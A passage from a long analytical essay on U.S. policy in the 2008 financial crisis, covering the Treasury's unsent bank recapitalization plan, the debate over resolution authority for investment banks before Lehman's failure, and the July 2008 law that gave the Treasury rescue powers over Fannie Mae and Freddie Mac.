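But the Treasury also expected a recovery. On March 17 the Fed had opened a lending program for investment banks, and Swagel writes that to the Treasury and many Wall Street economists, this seemed to remove the risk of another sudden collapse from a lack of cash. He and his colleagues expected a difficult second half of 2008, but thought tax rebates would support spending until growth rebounded in 2009. They expected the stimulus to add about $50 billion to demand and create 500,000 jobs. Then rising energy prices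 cost consumers about $40 billion, by the Treasury's later estimate, and canceled most of the benefit.

The Fed was not much gloomier. On April 30, the same month as the meeting about the memo, Bernanke told colleagues that they should "at least modestly congratulate ourselves" on making some progress, according to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014). The Fed had by then cut its main interest rate to 2 percent, and he was ready to pause the cuts.

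Treasury forecasts had been too hopeful before. In May 2007 its economists predicted that the foreclosure problem would peak in 2008 and then subside. FDIC staff pointed out that the model left out how careless lenders had become since 2005. In July 2008 the Treasury requested powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, believing that the companies' main problem was a lack of investor confidence. Paulson did not order a study of their solvency until July 28, two days before the powers became law. The results in August were that both looked deeply insolvent.

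Geithner remembers the spring differently in his 2019 essay, saying that by May the crisis was "only beginning to get scary" and that fears of recession grew through the summer. Swagel's version is probably the better guide to the mood at the Treasury, since he wrote it within months and it makes his department look bad. Geithner worked in New York, closer to the markets, and if he did propose in June that the government guarantee every bank's debt, he was more alarmed than most of his colleagues.

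Kashkari and Swagel correctly identified a shortage of capital at a time when most of the official response consisted of loans from the Fed. But they and their superiors underestimated how soon and how badly it would matter. An official who expects growth to return within a year has little reason to risk a fight in Congress over $500 billion, even with fairly good odds of winning. Political risk and the officials' optimism both help explain why the Treasury did not act, and the record does not show which would have been enough alone. I think that Congress would have been a real obstacle in April, but that officials did not yet want to find out whether it would approve the money.

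Paulson's aversion to nationalization made the request even less likely. He expected government owners to interfere in how banks were run, and he feared that nationalized banks would struggle to become profitable and return to private ownership. So he least wanted to ask for the option that would have added the most capital per dollar. But his staff did not rule it out. Geithner reports that after Bear Stearns, Treasury and Fed staff worked on a framework for emergency legislation that included the power to inject capital into individual firms, though that draft also stayed inside the government.

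### What the unsent plan was worth in the fall

The memo gave officials a list of options and a rough sense of scale when they needed both quickly. McCormick says it formed "the bones" of TARP. The table compares the memo with what followed.

| | Memo, April 2008 | Treasury request, September 2008 | Capital program, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $500 billion | $700 billion | $250 billion of TARP |
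| Method | Four options, with asset purchases the favorite | Purchases of mortgage-related assets | Purchases of preferred shares |
| Pricing | Not worked out | Auctions | 5 percent dividend for five years, then 9 percent |

The September request took up the option Paulson had liked in the spring. He planned to use reverse auctions, in which banks would compete to sell by offering lower prices. The Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* notes that he soon shelved them. There were more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities to price. Advisers told the Treasury that even test auctions of a few hundred million dollars of assets would probably have to wait until December.

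This delay is hard to blame on Congress. Officials could have designed an auction without a vote, and they had favored asset purchases since April. If they had thought a crash likely, they would probably have done more of this work over the summer. Secrecy may partly explain the delay, since hiring auction experts could have started rumors, and Swagel admits that the Treasury was disorganized. But the most likely explanation is that officials saw the plan as a precaution they would probably not need.

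Share purchases were much quicker to arrange. Before the House passed the rescue bill on October 3, Bernanke and Paulson's aides had told Paulson that capital injections would most likely be necessary, and he had agreed and told President Bush. The Treasury presented a program to the banks ten days after the vote. According to Jester and colleagues, each bank could sell the government preferred shares worth between 1 and 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. Preferred shares pay a set dividend, and these carried no vote, which partly met Paulson's objection to government control. Investors regarded them as weaker protection against losses than ordinary shares. The Treasury could not force banks to take part, so it set the dividend below the market rate to attract healthy banks as well as weak ones.

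That design relied only on knowledge available in April. If the staff had worked it out then, Paulson might have found share purchases easier to accept, and he would have had a more specific proposal to discuss privately with congressional leaders.

Waiting also ruled out one version of the program. The Treasury first considered matching the capital banks raised from private investors, but dropped the idea because by October even the strongest banks could hardly sell new shares to the public. Banks could still raise money in late 2007, although on expensive terms that did little to reassure the markets. A matching program in the spring would also have needed a law, but private investors could have supplied part of the capital.

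## Why could no one wind down a failing investment bank, and did officials ask for the power?

Officials kept their plans for recapitalizing banks inside the government, but before the crash they publicly asked for one new power, resolution authority over investment banks, which would let the government take over a failing firm and wind it down in an orderly way. The FDIC had long had this authority over ordinary banks. Paulson, Bernanke and the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, all called for the new power in June and July 2008. There is a public record of what officials told Congress about it and how members replied, but there is none for the $500 billion fund.

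### What the FDIC can do with a failing bank

When a bank fails, its supervisor closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and puts the FDIC in charge as receiver, so the bank does not go through bankruptcy court. The FDIC can sell the business to a healthy bank that weekend. If it has no buyer yet, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it runs itself, and move the deposits, loans and trading contracts there. The branches open on Monday. The shareholders, and usually the bondholders, keep only a claim on whatever is left of the failed bank.

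Bair (2008), in *Remarks by FDIC Chairman Sheila Bair to the Exchequer Club*, dates the bridge bank power to 1987. In 1984, the FDIC had used its own money to keep Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, open. The deal protected more than the insured deposits and needed the shareholders' approval. With a bridge bank, the FDIC can act without that approval and impose losses on both shareholders and creditors.

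Suppose a bank has assets of 96 and debts of 97, of which 60 are deposits and other short-term debts and 37 are bonds. The FDIC moves the assets and the short-term debts to a bridge bank, then sells it for its net value of 36. The bondholders get 36 for their 37, or about 97 cents on the dollar, and the shareholders get nothing. If the bank had collapsed instead and forced sales had brought in 10 percent less, the assets would have fetched 86.4. The short-term lenders would have taken their 60, leaving the bondholders 26.4, or 71 cents on the dollar. The bridge bank therefore saves the bondholders 9.6 without a taxpayer subsidy.

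Winding down a failed bank requires cash, because depositors may still want their money while the FDIC looks for a buyer. The deposit insurance fund advances the cash and later recovers what it can from the bank's assets and from charges on other banks. Since 1991 the FDIC has had to choose the method that costs the fund least. It can depart from that rule only under the systemic risk exception, which requires the agreement of two-thirds of its own board, two-thirds of the Fed's board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president.

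Derivatives are the most delicate part. These are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or another company's debt, and large banks hold many of them. The FDIC has one business day to decide what to do with them, and the bank's trading partners must wait. The FDIC has to keep or reject all of the bank's contracts with a given partner, so it can't keep only the profitable ones. A partner whose contracts move to the bridge bank cannot cancel them just because the old bank failed.

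### What happens to an investment bank

A failing investment bank's parent company goes into ordinary bankruptcy, normally because its own directors file for it. The court then stops most creditors from collecting, which gives the company time to reorganize or sell its assets. But Congress had exempted repos and most derivatives from this standstill, so as soon as the firm files, its trading partners can cancel these contracts, work out who owes what, and sell any collateral they hold.

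Congress wanted to spare a failed firm's trading partners a long wait that might ruin them too. This probably works when the firm is small, but when a large one fails, hundreds of trading partners may sell the same kinds of securities on the same morning.

Canceling contracts also destroys value directly. Suppose a firm has two matching contracts, one on which a partner owes it 10 and another on which it owes a different partner 10. The contracts offset each other, so price changes don't affect the firm. When it files for bankruptcy, both partners close out and charge it the cost of replacing their contract, say 1 each. The firm now collects 9 and owes 11, a loss of 2 even though no price has changed. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivative contracts, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the bankruptcy, *September 2008* (2011).

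| | Bank under the FDIC | Investment bank in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The supervisor | Usually the firm's own directors |
| Who runs the business | The FDIC, through a bridge bank, or a buyer | The firm's managers, under a court |
| Who provides cash | The deposit insurance fund | Private lenders, if any are willing |
| Trading partners | Must wait one business day, and cannot cancel contracts that the FDIC moves | Can cancel at once and sell collateral |
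| Main aim | Protecting depositors at the least cost | Settling creditors' claims fairly |

The bank procedure also has a drawback. In a speech at Chatham House, a research institute in London, on July 2, 2008, Paulson said that regulators' control limits disruption but can weaken market discipline. Bankruptcy makes lenders more careful because they know they will get no help with their losses, but in a crisis it may disrupt markets too much.

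### The requests of June and July

The Washington Times (2008) reported that Bair was the first official that year to call for powers to close investment banks. In her June 18 speech, she said the Fed had to invent a procedure for Bear Stearns "on the fly." She wanted a special receivership for investment banks, outside bankruptcy and modeled on the FDIC's.

Bair, who headed the only agency with real experience of winding down failed financial firms, was frank about how much remained unresolved, and she did not present a bill. Investment banks had no insurance fund, so someone had to decide whether to create one or charge the surviving firms afterward. If the government named in advance the firms it considered too dangerous to fail, lenders would treat them as safe. If it waited until a firm was in trouble, it would have a weak case for supervising that firm more strictly beforehand. Bair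 also left open who would act as receiver, and predicted "a stampede for the exit" rather than volunteers.

In a Washington speech at about the same time, Paulson said the procedures for winding down firms without insured deposits needed clarifying, according to Investment Executive's *U.S. Treasury head pushes oversight changes*. He also warned that the wider regulatory overhaul would not happen "easily or quickly."

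Paulson was more specific in London. He wanted flexible emergency powers that would make creditors and shareholders bear costs, and he wanted the administration to approve any use of public money. He said the trigger should be "very high, such as a bankruptcy filing." A high trigger would keep lenders from counting on a rescue. But a filing also frees trading partners to cancel their contracts, so the law would have had to suspend that right or the receiver would have arrived too late. Paulson did not address this, and he presented the proposal as one for the period "beyond the immediate market challenges of today."

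Bernanke joined the call for this power on July 8, and so did Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, which had bought Bear Stearns. The Washington Times already wrote that Congress was unlikely to act that year.

### The hearing of July 10

Two days later Paulson and Bernanke appeared together before the House Financial Services Committee. Lehman's shares plunged that morning, according to The New York Sun's *Bernanke Pitches Congress For More Regulatory Power*. The official transcript of the hearing is the House Committee on Financial Services' *Systemic Risk and the Financial Markets* (2008).

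Paulson said the work must begin "now and begin in earnest." Bernanke was more tentative. He said Congress "may wish to consider" new tools, but that the details needed more study. It was July of an election year and the subject was complex. Frank, the committee's chairman, asked both men whether they needed legislation at once or could "get by until the end of the year" without it.

Paulson ranked resolution authority above the other big reform on the table, a wider role for the Fed as guardian of financial stability. But he accepted that Congress could not grant such requests immediately, and Bernanke agreed with him. Frank summed up their answer as a preference for doing it right over doing it fast, and Bernanke agreed again. (The transcript has Frank saying "that we do it right and that we do it very quickly," but this is almost certainly a slip for "than." The New York Sun's reporter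 understood him that way, and nothing else he said that day fits the printed version.)

Three members then offered to move faster. Paul Kanjorski, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said a new Congress probably couldn't pass anything for at least nine months, and asked whether the Fed or the Treasury needed emergency legislation in the meantime. Paulson replied that he had seldom seen anyone hold a perfect hand, and that resolution powers "would be nice" to have. Kanjorski urged him to ask for any powers he needed before a catastrophe.

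Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, asked what Congress could do in the few weeks it had left. Paulson first wanted a stronger regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Second, he wanted work on resolution authority to start urgently, though he thought it would be hard to finish that year. A few minutes later he put resolution authority first on a list of reforms that "can be done quickly." He may have meant quickly by the standards of financial reform, since other items on his agenda would take years.

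John Campbell, a California Republican, asked most directly whether Paulson and Bernanke could handle the failure of a firm that was too big or too connected, and whether Congress could quickly give them anything to help. Paulson said more tools were urgently needed but doubted that Congress could reasonably supply "any tool right now." Bernanke said the Fed would gladly help if Congress was willing to act, and pointed out that investment banks had more cash than in March and could now borrow from the Fed.

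Near the end of the hearing, Jackie Speier, a newly elected California Democrat, said that another Bear Stearns could happen while members were campaigning for re-election, as it did less than ten weeks later. Frank told her it was a disservice to suggest that the authorities lacked power. He said people had talked about legislation, but "I haven't seen anybody draft anything," and neither the Treasury nor the Fed had "asked us specifically to do something." Both witnesses were present, and neither contradicted him. He closed by complaining that many people believe in urgency "in principle, but not on paper."

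Frank also had substantive reasons for waiting. He thought a bill might get stuck in the Senate and unsettle the markets, and that passing a rushed law only to amend it months later would be worse. But his assurance that existing powers were enough to get through a crisis was badly wrong, and Paulson and Bernanke had encouraged him to believe it.

### A refusal, or a request nobody pressed?

Frank, whose committee would have written the bill, said that members could not finish it in time even if they started that day. Paulson told Castle that he expected little that year "because we have heard from you," which suggests that members had already told him this in private. Bernanke mentioned personal discussions with congressional leaders about how to handle failing firms. These remarks fit Paulson's later account of the meeting at which Frank told him that only a loud warning about Lehman might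 get Congress to act.

Later events also support the officials. On the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, Paulson told reporters at the White House (2008) that the government needed "major authorities to wind down" firms without insured deposits. Yet EESA did not include those powers, and Congress enacted a resolution regime only in July 2010, after an election had given one party both the presidency and Congress. If it took that long after the disaster, Congress would probably not have passed a full regime in the summer of 2008.

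A temporary power was a smaller request, though, and Kanjorski came close to offering one. Spencer Bachus, the committee's senior Republican, had opened the hearing by saying he wanted to learn how to provide for the orderly winding down of a large firm. Some members would surely have objected, since Ron Paul of Texas blamed the Fed for the whole crisis and others worried about making the government a guarantor of Wall Street. But there was no bill, so nobody counted votes.

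The officials could have supplied a draft, but by July Frank had apparently seen no legal text for any of the emergency framework they discussed after Bear Stearns, if their staff had written any. The financial industry's lobby had written its own proposal, a Systemic Risk Reduction Act, which Kanjorski mentioned at the hearing and described as being about stronger supervision.

Bernanke gave the best reason for not pressing harder. When Al Green, a Texas Democrat, worried that new legislation might make investors think a failure was imminent, Bernanke answered that an advantage of a deliberate process was that investors would see Congress was not dealing with an immediate crisis. Officials could therefore propose the reform in public without causing alarm, as long as they did not seem to be in a hurry. Lehman's shares were falling that morning, and if Paulson had told Campbell that he did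 need the power by August, traders would have concluded that a failure was imminent.

This explains his answers in an open hearing, but not why Frank had no draft. A private draft might have leaked, but Congress soon showed that it could legislate quickly on a request that did alarm the markets. Three days after the hearing, the Treasury asked for rescue powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it had them by the end of the month.

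Officials seem to have asked for resolution authority for the next crisis, expecting to manage this one without it. In a November 2008 speech at the Reagan Library, Paulson recalled that after Bear Stearns he and Bernanke spoke of needing the authority "in the future" but recognized that in the near term they would rely on existing tools. On July 22, 2008, in a speech the U.S. Treasury published, he again asked for powers to wind down large firms, and again presented the subject as one beyond "today's market challenges." Congress did not refuse this request, but its leaders discouraged it, and the officials accepted that with little resistance.

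### Would it have changed what happened to Lehman?

In *Testimony by Henry M. Paulson, Jr.*, written for the same House committee, Paulson (2010) said officials had "sorely felt" the need for the power when Lehman failed, and that with it "the situation would have ended quite differently." His staff had reviewed their legal options before the failure. They found that the SEC could perhaps protect some customers' collateral and the Fed might take over some of Lehman's repos, but nobody could take charge of the firm itself or be sure of dealing with its derivatives.

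Paulson was probably right about the derivatives. A receiver who could make trading partners keep their contracts for even a day or two would have prevented some of the cancellations and forced sales. But Paulson had an interest in making the claim, because it shifts the blame for Lehman from his decisions to the law. It is also hard to reconcile with his November 2008 speech, in which he called it naive at best to treat Lehman's failure as the cause of the September crisis. He argued then that AIG and Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, would have collapsed anyway. The two statements are compatible only if resolution authority would have made Lehman's failure more orderly without preventing the wider panic.

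A receiver's first practical difficulty would have been funding. New York Fed staff put Lehman's borrowing in one part of the repo market at roughly $200 billion, supplied by a small number of lenders. A receiver would have had to persuade those lenders to stay or replace their cash, and as Bair had said in June, investment banks had no fund for this. The Fed might have lent more comfortably to a bridge company than to Lehman, because the bondholders would have been left with the old firm and would have absorbed losses before the Fed did. In the earlier example, the bridge bank has assets of 96 against short-term debts of 60. In his 2010 testimony, Paulson asked for a power to make emergency loans during a liquidation, and so conceded that a right to take over the firm would not have been enough.

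Losses for bondholders would also have hurt people outside the firm. The money market fund that set off the run on September 16 had bought Lehman's short-term debt, and its investors fled when that debt became nearly worthless. Bair assumed that general creditors would take significant losses even in a systemic emergency, and Paulson wanted them to bear costs too. Smaller losses might have spared the fund, but a receiver who followed their plans might well have started the same run. Protecting the fund would have meant bailing out lenders, which both wanted to avoid.

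Lehman's structure would have further complicated a rescue or wind-down. It did much of its trading through a London subsidiary, which went into administration, the British form of insolvency, the same day the parent filed for bankruptcy in New York. An American receiver could not have ordered an English court to keep that company's contracts in force. Bair had found that links between a bank, its parent and its affiliates complicated planning even for American banks, and Lehman had many subsidiaries in many countries.

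A receiver would also have needed time to prepare. If Congress had passed the power along with HERA on July 30, the receiver would have had less than seven weeks before Lehman failed. The FDIC had been able to set up bridge banks for two decades and had rehearsed the failure of a very large bank, but in June 2008 it was still preparing a proposal on what derivatives records troubled banks must keep. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators knew far less about Lehman. They could see how many derivatives it held and their estimated value, but not the terms or who was on the other side.

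In August Patrick Parkinson, a senior economist at the Fed, tried to fill this gap. New York Fed officials were very reluctant to ask Lehman for its master agreements, the basic contracts with its trading partners, because asking would send a "huge negative signal." One meeting with Lehman about derivatives had already caused a stir. Early in September, Parkinson circulated a draft letter requesting the information, and he and others were to write a "playbook" for the failure of an investment bank. Lehman failed before they could use either.

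A law might have helped most with this problem. If every large investment bank had been required to file a list of its contracts, nobody could have taken a request to Lehman as a sign of trouble. Paulson proposed something similar in 2010, when he said all large firms should prepare a road map for their own liquidation well ahead of any failure. The law would have had to be in place months ahead to help, so this argument supports asking for it in March more than in July.

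Even a well-prepared receiver deals with one firm at a time. Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*, support resolution authority but argue that a firm-by-firm approach could not have handled a crisis like that of 2007–08, which may require capital for the whole financial sector. The failure of Washington Mutual on September 25 supports their argument. The FDIC had the powers over it that officials lacked over Lehman, and sold its banking business to JPMorgan overnight. Depositors lost nothing, but bondholders took heavy losses, and by the next day depositors and lenders were pulling money out of Wachovia, a much larger bank.

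## What did Congress grant before the panic of September 2008?

At the July 10 hearing, Paulson doubted that Congress could give him any new tool soon. Three days later he asked for the power to put unlimited money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and he had it by July 30. This is the strongest evidence against the officials' argument, because Congress authorized a huge rescue, including capital injections, almost seven weeks before Lehman Brothers failed.

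The two companies bought home loans from lenders, bundled them into securities, and charged a fee to guarantee investors against default. They also held a large portfolio of mortgages and mortgage securities. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half the country's total. Private shareholders owned the companies, but most investors assumed the government would pay the companies' debts if the companies couldn't.

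### A failed reform and a quick stimulus

In 1992, Congress set the minimum capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at 2.5 percent of the assets they owned and 0.45 percent of the mortgages they only guaranteed. Guaranteeing a $200,000 mortgage therefore required $900 of capital. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), could not change these minimums.

In the fall of 2006 Paulson tried and failed to get a bill strengthening OFHEO through Congress. Swagel reports that some White House staff also opposed the effort, because they feared a weak compromise that would make the companies look more like government bodies without really controlling them. Paulson later told senators that people had warned him he had no chance and that the subject was "a holy war." Chuck Hagel, a Republican senator from Nebraska, recalled that about six years earlier he had found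 no co-sponsor in either party for a similar bill.

This fits the officials' claim that members will not act against a danger they cannot see. But the companies also fought reform. *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), written by Treasury officials of the time, describes a lobbying operation without equal in Washington, which held events in the districts of influential members and gave heavily to campaigns. The companies would not fight a bill to rescue them in the same way.

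The stimulus of February 2008 went much better. The administration proposed it in early January, when the economy was weakening but few voters had felt a recession, and Bush signed it in mid-February. Swagel says the White House would have preferred a longer-lasting tax cut but agreed not to fight for one. On the morning of the deal with House leaders, Treasury staff reported that a compromise could be weeks away, but the two sides settled the details late that evening. Divided government could act quickly on a forecast, although members find it far easier to send voters nearly $100 billion in checks than to rescue a bank.

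The same law temporarily let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee larger mortgages, up to $729,750 in expensive areas. OFHEO, their regulator, loosened its limits on them early that year so that they could support the housing market. *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015) reports that the companies added more than $600 billion of mortgage exposure in the year to mid-2008. By then they had about $54 billion of capital against $5.5 trillion of exposure, so losses of 1 percent would have wiped out their capital.

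### Seventeen days in July

In early July a Wall Street analyst suggested that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might need as much as $75 billion of new capital. Between July 8 and July 15, Fannie Mae's shares fell from $17.51 to $7.02 and Freddie Mac's from $13.46 to $5.26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*. A year earlier both had traded above $60. On Friday, July 11, the FDIC took over the failed lender IndyMac. The same day, the Senate passed a housing bill that would give Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a stronger regulator, and Paulson could attach a rescue to it.

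Paulson again feared what would happen if Congress refused his request. He calls the situation a "catch-22" in his memoir, as quoted by Jester and colleagues. He reduced the risk by calling congressional leaders before he announced anything. He also got the Fed to agree to lend to the companies while Congress debated. Bernanke agreed partly because Paulson told him Congress seemed likely to approve. Paulson presented the plan on the steps of the Treasury on Sunday, July 13.

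He defended it two days later at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, published as *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2010). He said the proposal was "not prompted by any sudden deterioration in conditions," that OFHEO considered both companies adequately capitalized, and that he had no immediate plans to use the money. Richard Shelby of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican, asked why they were meeting if the companies were safe and sound, then answered that "we all know why we are here."

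Senators mostly worried about the lack of a dollar limit. The Associated Press' *Paulson sees mortgage assistance as backup* (2008) reported that Jim Bunning, a Kentucky Republican, complained of a "blank check," and that three Democrats, including the committee's chairman, Christopher Dodd, raised the same concern. Paulson replied that if you have a squirt gun in your pocket, you may have to take it out, but if you have a bazooka and people know it, "you may not have to take it out."

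Suppose a company has $20 billion of debt falling due and cannot borrow from anyone else. If the Treasury may lend it only $5 billion, the company can count on repaying just a quarter of the debt, so each lender rushes to be repaid first and the money soon runs out. If the Treasury may lend any amount, all the lenders are safe, so they have no reason to pull out and the Treasury may never have to lend. This reasoning is sound for a run on a solvent company, but if the company is insolvent, even an unlimited fund does not protect the Treasury from losses.

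Paulson also had a less public reason for not giving a figure. His aides write that people might have taken a specific number to mean that the Treasury had measured the companies' capital shortfall, which it had not.

On July 22, the Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated the plan's expected cost at $25 billion over two years. It thought there was probably a better than 50 percent chance that the Treasury would never use the power, and an almost 5 percent chance of more than $100 billion in additional losses. The $25 billion was an average over thousands of possible paths for house prices, so if half of those paths cost nothing, the other half would cost $50 billion on average.

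The office added that markets already seemed to assume Congress would approve, and that a refusal could now cause turmoil. Paulson's request had made refusal more dangerous, which put pressure on Congress to agree. The officials usually describe this danger as a reason not to ask.

The House passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA) on July 23 by 272 votes to 152. House Republicans voted 149 to 45 against it, so the Republican administration's request passed the House mainly on Democratic votes. The Senate passed the bill on July 26 by 72 to 13, and Bush signed it on July 30.

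### What the law allowed

| | Before HERA | Under HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury purchases of the companies' debt | Up to $2.25 billion from each | Any amount, until the end of 2009 |
| Treasury purchases of their shares | Not allowed | Any amount, until the end of 2009, if the company agreed |
| Regulator | OFHEO, which could not change the minimum capital | The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), with broader powers and advice from the Fed |
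| Conservatorship (government control of a company that keeps operating) | Possible on paper, but without money | Possible without asking Congress, and with Treasury money |
| Receivership | Not allowed | Allowed |

The $2.25 billion credit lines dated from the early 1970s, when Freddie Mac was a small company. The Treasury would have to borrow to buy the companies' securities, so the only limit on the new purchases was the debt ceiling, the legal maximum on what the federal government may owe. Congress raised the ceiling by $800 billion in the same law. On paper, Paulson therefore had more money available for two companies in July than he would request for the whole banking system in September.

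Writers disagree about how much of the conservatorship power was new. Frame and colleagues say the regulator had held it since 1992 but had no money to support a company it took over. Swagel says officials would still have needed Congress's approval to use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* concludes that before HERA no clear legal authority existed to deal with the companies' insolvency. In practice, officials could not have carried out a credible takeover before July 30.

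Receivership is a form of resolution authority, and Congress modeled it closely on the FDIC's powers over banks. *GSE Regulatory Reform Rescue* (2008), a guide to the law by the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics, describes rules in it to protect derivatives contracts. Congress created this power for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the same month that Frank, Paulson and Bernanke agreed to put it off for investment banks, which were far smaller. Members had debated the powers over the two mortgage companies for years and had a text to vote on. No one had shown Frank a draft for investment banks.

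Jester and colleagues complain that the companies' friends in Congress added the requirement that a company agree to any government investment, which became "a serious constraint." But Paulson had already publicly offered this condition on July 15, when he told the Senate committee that the Treasury and the company would both agree on the terms, and that he had promised the companies not to force an investment on them.

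### From standby power to takeover

Paulson had described the companies' trouble as a shortage of confidence. After the law passed, bank examiners from the Fed and other agencies could inspect the companies' books for the first time, and the Treasury brought in the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The Fed's examiners estimated that the two companies could together lose $60 billion to $70 billion, more than their total capital. Morgan Stanley found "capital holes amounting to tens of billions of dollars," according to the Cato Institute, and the estimated need for government capital was over $100 billion.

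The companies still met their legal capital minimums, partly because they counted future tax savings that would be worth something only if they made profits again. Bank regulators would have excluded those savings from capital, as Frame and colleagues do in these figures for mid-2008.

| Billions of dollars | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Reported capital | 41.2 | 12.9 |
| Future tax savings counted as assets | 20.6 | 18.4 |
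| Capital without them | 20.6 | −5.5 |

Fannie Mae's remaining $20.6 billion was overstated because the company had set aside too little for mortgages that were likely to default.

These findings ruled out a simple investment. The companies' directors had a duty to their shareholders and would probably have rejected terms that protected taxpayers, and news of long negotiations would have leaked. So Paulson decided to invest only after the FHFA had taken control of the companies and could accept the Treasury's terms itself.

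The FHFA nearly obstructed the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On August 25 the Treasury learned that the agency's examiners had just written to both companies confirming that they had enough capital. Staff from the Fed and another bank regulator had to persuade the examiners to reverse that judgment. Swagel thinks the examiners found it hard to admit that firms they had overseen for years had gone so wrong. The companies' own managers insisted to the end that the firms were sound, although Jester and colleagues remember that the worst case at each meeting became the best case at the next.

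Paulson, Bernanke and the FHFA's director, James Lockhart, then met the companies' leaders and got both boards to consent. If the boards had resisted, Paulson could have announced that he was unwilling to invest taxpayers' money in the companies, which would probably have caused them to collapse. On Sunday, September 7, the government announced the conservatorships and replaced both chief executives.

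The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. Whenever a company's debts exceeded its assets, the Treasury would pay the difference and receive more preferred shares, which paid a 10 percent dividend. The Treasury also received the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares. At 80 percent, accounting rules would have required the government to add trillions of dollars of the companies' debts to its own books.

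The Treasury's power to invest in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ended in December 2009, but their losses could continue for years. Before the deadline, officials signed a promise with no end date that let the companies draw money afterward. They worried that members of Congress would accuse them of evading the law, but few did. The promise's $100 billion limit was improvised. Officials had wanted no limit, but Justice Department lawyers advised them to set one, and Swagel says the Treasury never discussed the number widely.

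The companies drew $187.5 billion by the end of 2011, more than seven times the expected cost in the July estimate. They had paid $225.5 billion in dividends by the end of 2014. Frame and colleagues caution that taxpayers did not necessarily come out ahead, because the Treasury took an enormous risk in 2008 and any private investor would have charged heavily for it.

### Did the power calm the markets?

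Paulson's announcement did not reassure shareholders. On July 14, the first trading day after it, Fannie Mae's shares rose 20 percent in early trading but ended the day about 5 percent down. Shareholders had good reason to sell, because Paulson had promised to protect taxpayers if he invested, which meant that existing owners would probably lose most of what they had. This must also have discouraged potential buyers of new shares, so the backstop may have made it harder for the companies to raise private capital.

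Lenders to the companies reacted differently. Fannie Mae could still borrow throughout August, although the gap between its five-year borrowing rate and the Treasury's grew from about 0.65 percentage points in early June to 0.94 points by September 5. Swagel interprets this to mean that investors mostly believed in the government's backing but doubted that the companies were solvent. On the first trading day after the takeover, the gap on five-year debt shrank by about 0.3 points, and within a week ordinary mortgage rates had fallen by about 0.4 points.

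So having the power calmed lenders less than using it did. Having it may still have prevented a run in July, when foreign investors held about $800 billion of the companies' debt, but no one can know what would have happened without it. The bazooka argument was wrong in this case because the companies had real losses as well as nervous lenders.

The request also probably did not alert investors to a problem they had missed. The shares lost about half their value in the two weeks around the announcement, but much of that fall came before the announcement. By July 11 the stock market valued the two companies at a combined $11 billion. Officials, however, learned of the insolvency only after the law gave the Fed's examiners access to the books. If Congress had granted that access in 2006, the Treasury might have known how much capital the companies lacked before it had to ask for money.

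### How far does the example reach?

HERA contradicts Swagel's belief that Congress would not create a rescue fund and leave it idle. Paulson told senators that he had no plan to use the money, and they approved it on that understanding. HERA also weakens the claim that officials could not risk a public request. Paulson made one in a falling market for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose failure would have been worse than Lehman's. He limited the danger by consulting congressional leaders first and arranging for the Fed to lend to the companies until Congress acted. He could have done the same for the banks, at least in part, since the Fed was already lending to investment banks.

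Bernanke's view that Congress would never have acted without the failure of some large firm is hard to defend after what Congress granted in July, unless IndyMac counts. It was a large lender, but tiny compared with Lehman. Swagel's more moderate view, that officials had to show that a crisis was imminent, is easier to defend. Members had watched shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fall 60 percent in a week. In 2006, when the two companies looked profitable and safe, Congress had not even strengthened their regulator.

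A request for the banks would still have been harder to pass. Investors around the world already treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as government borrowers, so members of Congress could tell themselves they were honoring an old promise. Shelby still worried about turning an implied guarantee into a real one. Nobody had made such a promise to Lehman's lenders. Fannie and Freddie were also involved in about 70 percent of new mortgages, which let Paulson argue that the plan helped anyone who wanted to buy or refinance a house, an argument he would have struggled to make for an investment bank.

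HERA included concessions to Democrats: the $300 billion program for struggling homeowners, a trust fund for affordable housing that the two companies would pay for, a tax credit for home buyers, and a property tax deduction of up to $1,000 for couples who did not itemize. Dodd pointed out at the hearing that critics had spent most of the past year calling his party's ideas for preventing foreclosures "costly bailouts," and that the administration now wanted a rescue of its own. Democrats could vote for the package as help for homeowners, whatever they thought of the two companies.

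That explains why the bill passed, but it also suggests a bargain officials could have tried for the banks. Congress was working on housing aid throughout spring 2008, and the Treasury already had its list of ways to recapitalize the banking system, but no one proposed combining the two. Democrats might have refused, as Swagel expected, to back something less popular than HERA without more Republican votes, although in July they passed a rescue that fewer than a quarter of House Republicans supported.

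The success in July may have made the next request harder. Paulson had told Congress that a large enough power would probably stay unused, and after he had to use that power, reporters kept repeating his remark about the bazooka. Eleven days after the takeover, he returned to congressional leaders to ask for $700 billion.

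## Could the Federal Reserve have saved Lehman under the law it already had?

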